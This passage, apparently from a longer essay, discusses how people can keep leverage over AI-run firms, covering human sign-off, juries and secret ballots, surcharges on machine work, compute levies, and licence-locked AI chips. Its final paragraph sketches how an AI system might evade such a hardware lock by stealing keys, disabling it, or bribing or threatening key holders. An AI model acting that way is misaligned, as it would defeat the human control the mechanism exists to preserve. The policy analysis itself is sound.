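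But these concessions were about credit and publicity, and the companies continued to prove theorems. In October, OpenAI released a batch of results, including two on the Kakeya conjecture, which asks how much space a needle needs to turn in every direction. If a journal refuses a paper because its author is an AI system, the company can post it online and let anyone check the proof in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute does require publication and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its $1 million prize for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians could withhold that acceptance, but the prize is worth no more than the computing credits Anthropic offered a group of undergraduates.

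### The price of one signature

Suppose an insurer needs a doctor's signature to reject a claim. If only one doctor could sign, she could charge almost as much as the rejection was worth to the insurer. With thousands of doctors available, the insurer only has to pay a willing one for her time, and it may not need much of it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer program to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds costs about 7 cents, and 300,000 signatures cost $20,000. At ten minutes each, they would have cost $10 million.

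People also sell their legal standing cheaply. In 1998, an official review estimated that the 575 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships between them. An AI system that needed human directors could hire them in the same way, and they might never learn that they were working for an AI.

Even a conscientious overseer may add little. In a 2022 paper, the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Overseers often defer to the machine when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right. The company can still benefit from their presence by blaming them for mistakes they had no real chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

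Courts can sometimes treat a decision as automated even if a person nominally approved it. EU data-protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rule by having an employee formally approve each decision.

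A person whose approval is required has leverage only if she can refuse without losing her position. In London in 1670, a jury would not convict the Quaker William Penn of holding an unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up for two nights without food and then fined them. One of them, Edward Bushel, refused to pay, and a higher court ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers no comparable protection. An overseer may have the power to stop a hiring system, but she usually works for the company that wants to use it, which can replace her if she stops it too often.

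The rules can change. The EU postponed Article 14 by 16 months before it began to apply. President Donald Trump has warned US states not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that they were increasingly doing so. None of the state personhood laws has an expiry date, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. Rules also vary between countries. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes Thaler's argument that China and the United Kingdom give some copyright protection to AI-generated works.

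### Why a majority is harder to replace

A company can't replace a majority of voters the way it can replace a signer. If it needs one signature, it can ask many people and take the first who agrees. If it needs a change in the law, it has to win over enough voters or their representatives, and each vote counts equally however much the voter produces. This is why pensioners do so well, and why voters could reject data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures on US ballots in November 2026, whether or not they had ever worked in one.

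Votes keep this value partly because they are hard to sell. Until 1958, Chilean landowners could find out how their tenants voted, since each party printed its own ballot papers. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found in a 2008 study that right-wing parties, which the landowners favoured, did much better in places with many dependent tenants. After Chile introduced an effective secret ballot, the difference disappeared. Tenants could now defy their landlords without being found out, even though they were no more productive than before.

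This is encouraging, because a fairly small legal change gave real influence to people with almost no economic power. But a secret ballot might not protect voters from a landlord who could use an AI system to infer accurately from their messages and purchases how they had voted.

Rule-makers also depend on people who carry out the rules. If a company ignored a ban on automated hiring, officials could fine it or close its offices. If the officials and police were AI systems that obeyed the company, voters could not enforce any law against it. Keeping human police, soldiers and judges may therefore be worth the expense even if machines would be better at the job, since some of those people would refuse an illegal order. General Xu's case shows that one refusal isn't enough. But a government runs a greater risk of refusal when it needs 10,000 soldiers to agree than when it needs one engineer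 to activate a system.

### A surcharge on machines

Voters could also use their power over the law to keep people employed. Suppose a person costs 40 an hour and a machine that does the same work costs 10. A surcharge of 30 on each hour of work the machine does would make the two equally expensive:

surcharge needed = cost of the person − cost of the machine

| Machine's cost per hour of work | Surcharge needed | Surcharge as a multiple of the machine's cost |
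|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 5 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 38 | 19 |
| 1 | 39 | 39 |

The surcharge never rises above 40, but it becomes very large relative to the machine's cost. If that cost dropped 20 percent a year, it would fall from 10 to 2 in a little over seven years.

No government has tried anything close to this. In a 2023 paper, the economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best tax on robots in the United States would be between 1 and 3.7 percent. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads. They wanted to reduce inequality without giving up too much output, and a 1,900 percent surcharge would be very hard to justify on those terms.

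The obvious objection is that the work is wasteful. If buyers pay 40 for an hour of human work that a machine could do for 2, they pay 38 more than they have to. The government could let the machine do the work, still collect the 38 from buyers, and give it to the worker, who would have nearly the same income without having to work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply, correctly, that this makes the worker dependent on the state. But a worker whose job exists only because of a surcharge also depends on the state, and loses the job if the government lowers the rate.

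A surcharge also protects workers' jobs much more than their leverage. If the technicians went on strike, the company could buy machines at 2, pay the surcharge of 38 and be no worse off, apart from the time it took to install them. The technicians therefore could not push their pay above 40 for long, and most of the leverage would belong to the people who set the surcharge. A ban would give the technicians more leverage, because only other people could replace them. The East Coast dockworkers' contract, for example, bans some machines outright.

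A surcharge that worked perfectly would raise no money, because nobody would use the machines. If it were too low to stop automation, it could raise a lot of money, which the government could use to support people who had lost their jobs. A finance ministry might therefore come to prefer a surcharge that lets automation continue.

### Places that do not charge it

A country with a surcharge would have to compete with countries that had none. Suppose a product takes one hour of this work and 40 worth of other inputs. It costs 80 to make where the surcharge applies and 42 where it doesn't. A factory that moved abroad could sell the product for 60, a quarter less than it costs its old rivals to make, and still earn 18 on each sale. Hairdressers and dockworkers would be safer than factory workers or accountants, because their work has to happen in a particular place.

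The country could try to charge imports at the border, as the EU began to do in 2026 for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. Inspectors can measure the emissions from a furnace, but nobody can tell from a finished shirt or a set of accounts how much of the work a machine did, or how long a person would have taken to do it.

An international agreement would need a common definition of machine work, inspections, and penalties that grew as machines got cheaper. If inspectors caught one undeclared hour in ten, a company that saved 38 on each hour would profit from cheating unless the fine for each hour caught was more than 380, or 190 times the machine's hourly cost.

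It would also need to remove the gains from staying out. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. If one country taxes a company's profits too lightly, others can collect the difference, so a low rate attracts less business. The agreement shows that countries can cooperate on something like this, but also how that cooperation can fail. The United States objected, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so the United States would again have the most to lose from a surcharge and be best able to refuse it.

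A levy on compute would be simpler to collect, because TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. But it would raise the cost of every use of AI, including those that help people do their jobs. Governments with military rivals would also hesitate to make their own AI more expensive.

### AI that assists workers

Governments could start by removing incentives to automate. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax rate on labour was 25.5 to 33.5 percent, compared with about 5 percent on software and equipment. In 2023, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed making these rates more equal, giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI, and spending public money on tools that make workers more capable. Drago and Laine recommend similar tools as a defence against the intelligence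 curse.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that people lose bargaining power when AI imitates them but remain indispensable when it helps them do new things. With Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, he also studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers who got an AI assistant. The workers solved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and beginners gained about twice that. But the assistant had learned from the conversations of the best workers, who gained little. It made beginners more valuable and experts easier to replace, so a tool that assists workers doesn't necessarily protect their leverage.

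Assistance also has to compete with machines that work alone. Suppose a person costs 40 an hour and the machine could do the whole job by itself. Pairing them is cheaper for each unit of output only if

output of the pair ÷ output of the machine alone > 1 + 40 ÷ cost of the machine

A person and a machine together have to produce more than 5 times as much as the machine alone when the machine costs 10, and more than 21 times as much when it costs 2. Few jobs are likely to show so large a gain. Policies that favour machines that assist people are therefore most useful while machines still can't do the whole job, and they might extend that period by directing research away from full automation.

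None of these policies would restrain an AI system that could ignore the law, but engineers could build dependence into the hardware. A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describes AI chips that would stop working after a certain amount of use unless someone renewed their licence with a cryptographic key. This limit would not need a court to enforce it, though an AI system might steal the keys, disable the lock or get chips without one. If five of nine key holders had to approve each renewal, five refusals would stop the chips, and anyone who wanted to keep them running would have to bribe or threaten up to five people. Everyone else could influence the decision only through whatever control they had over the nine.
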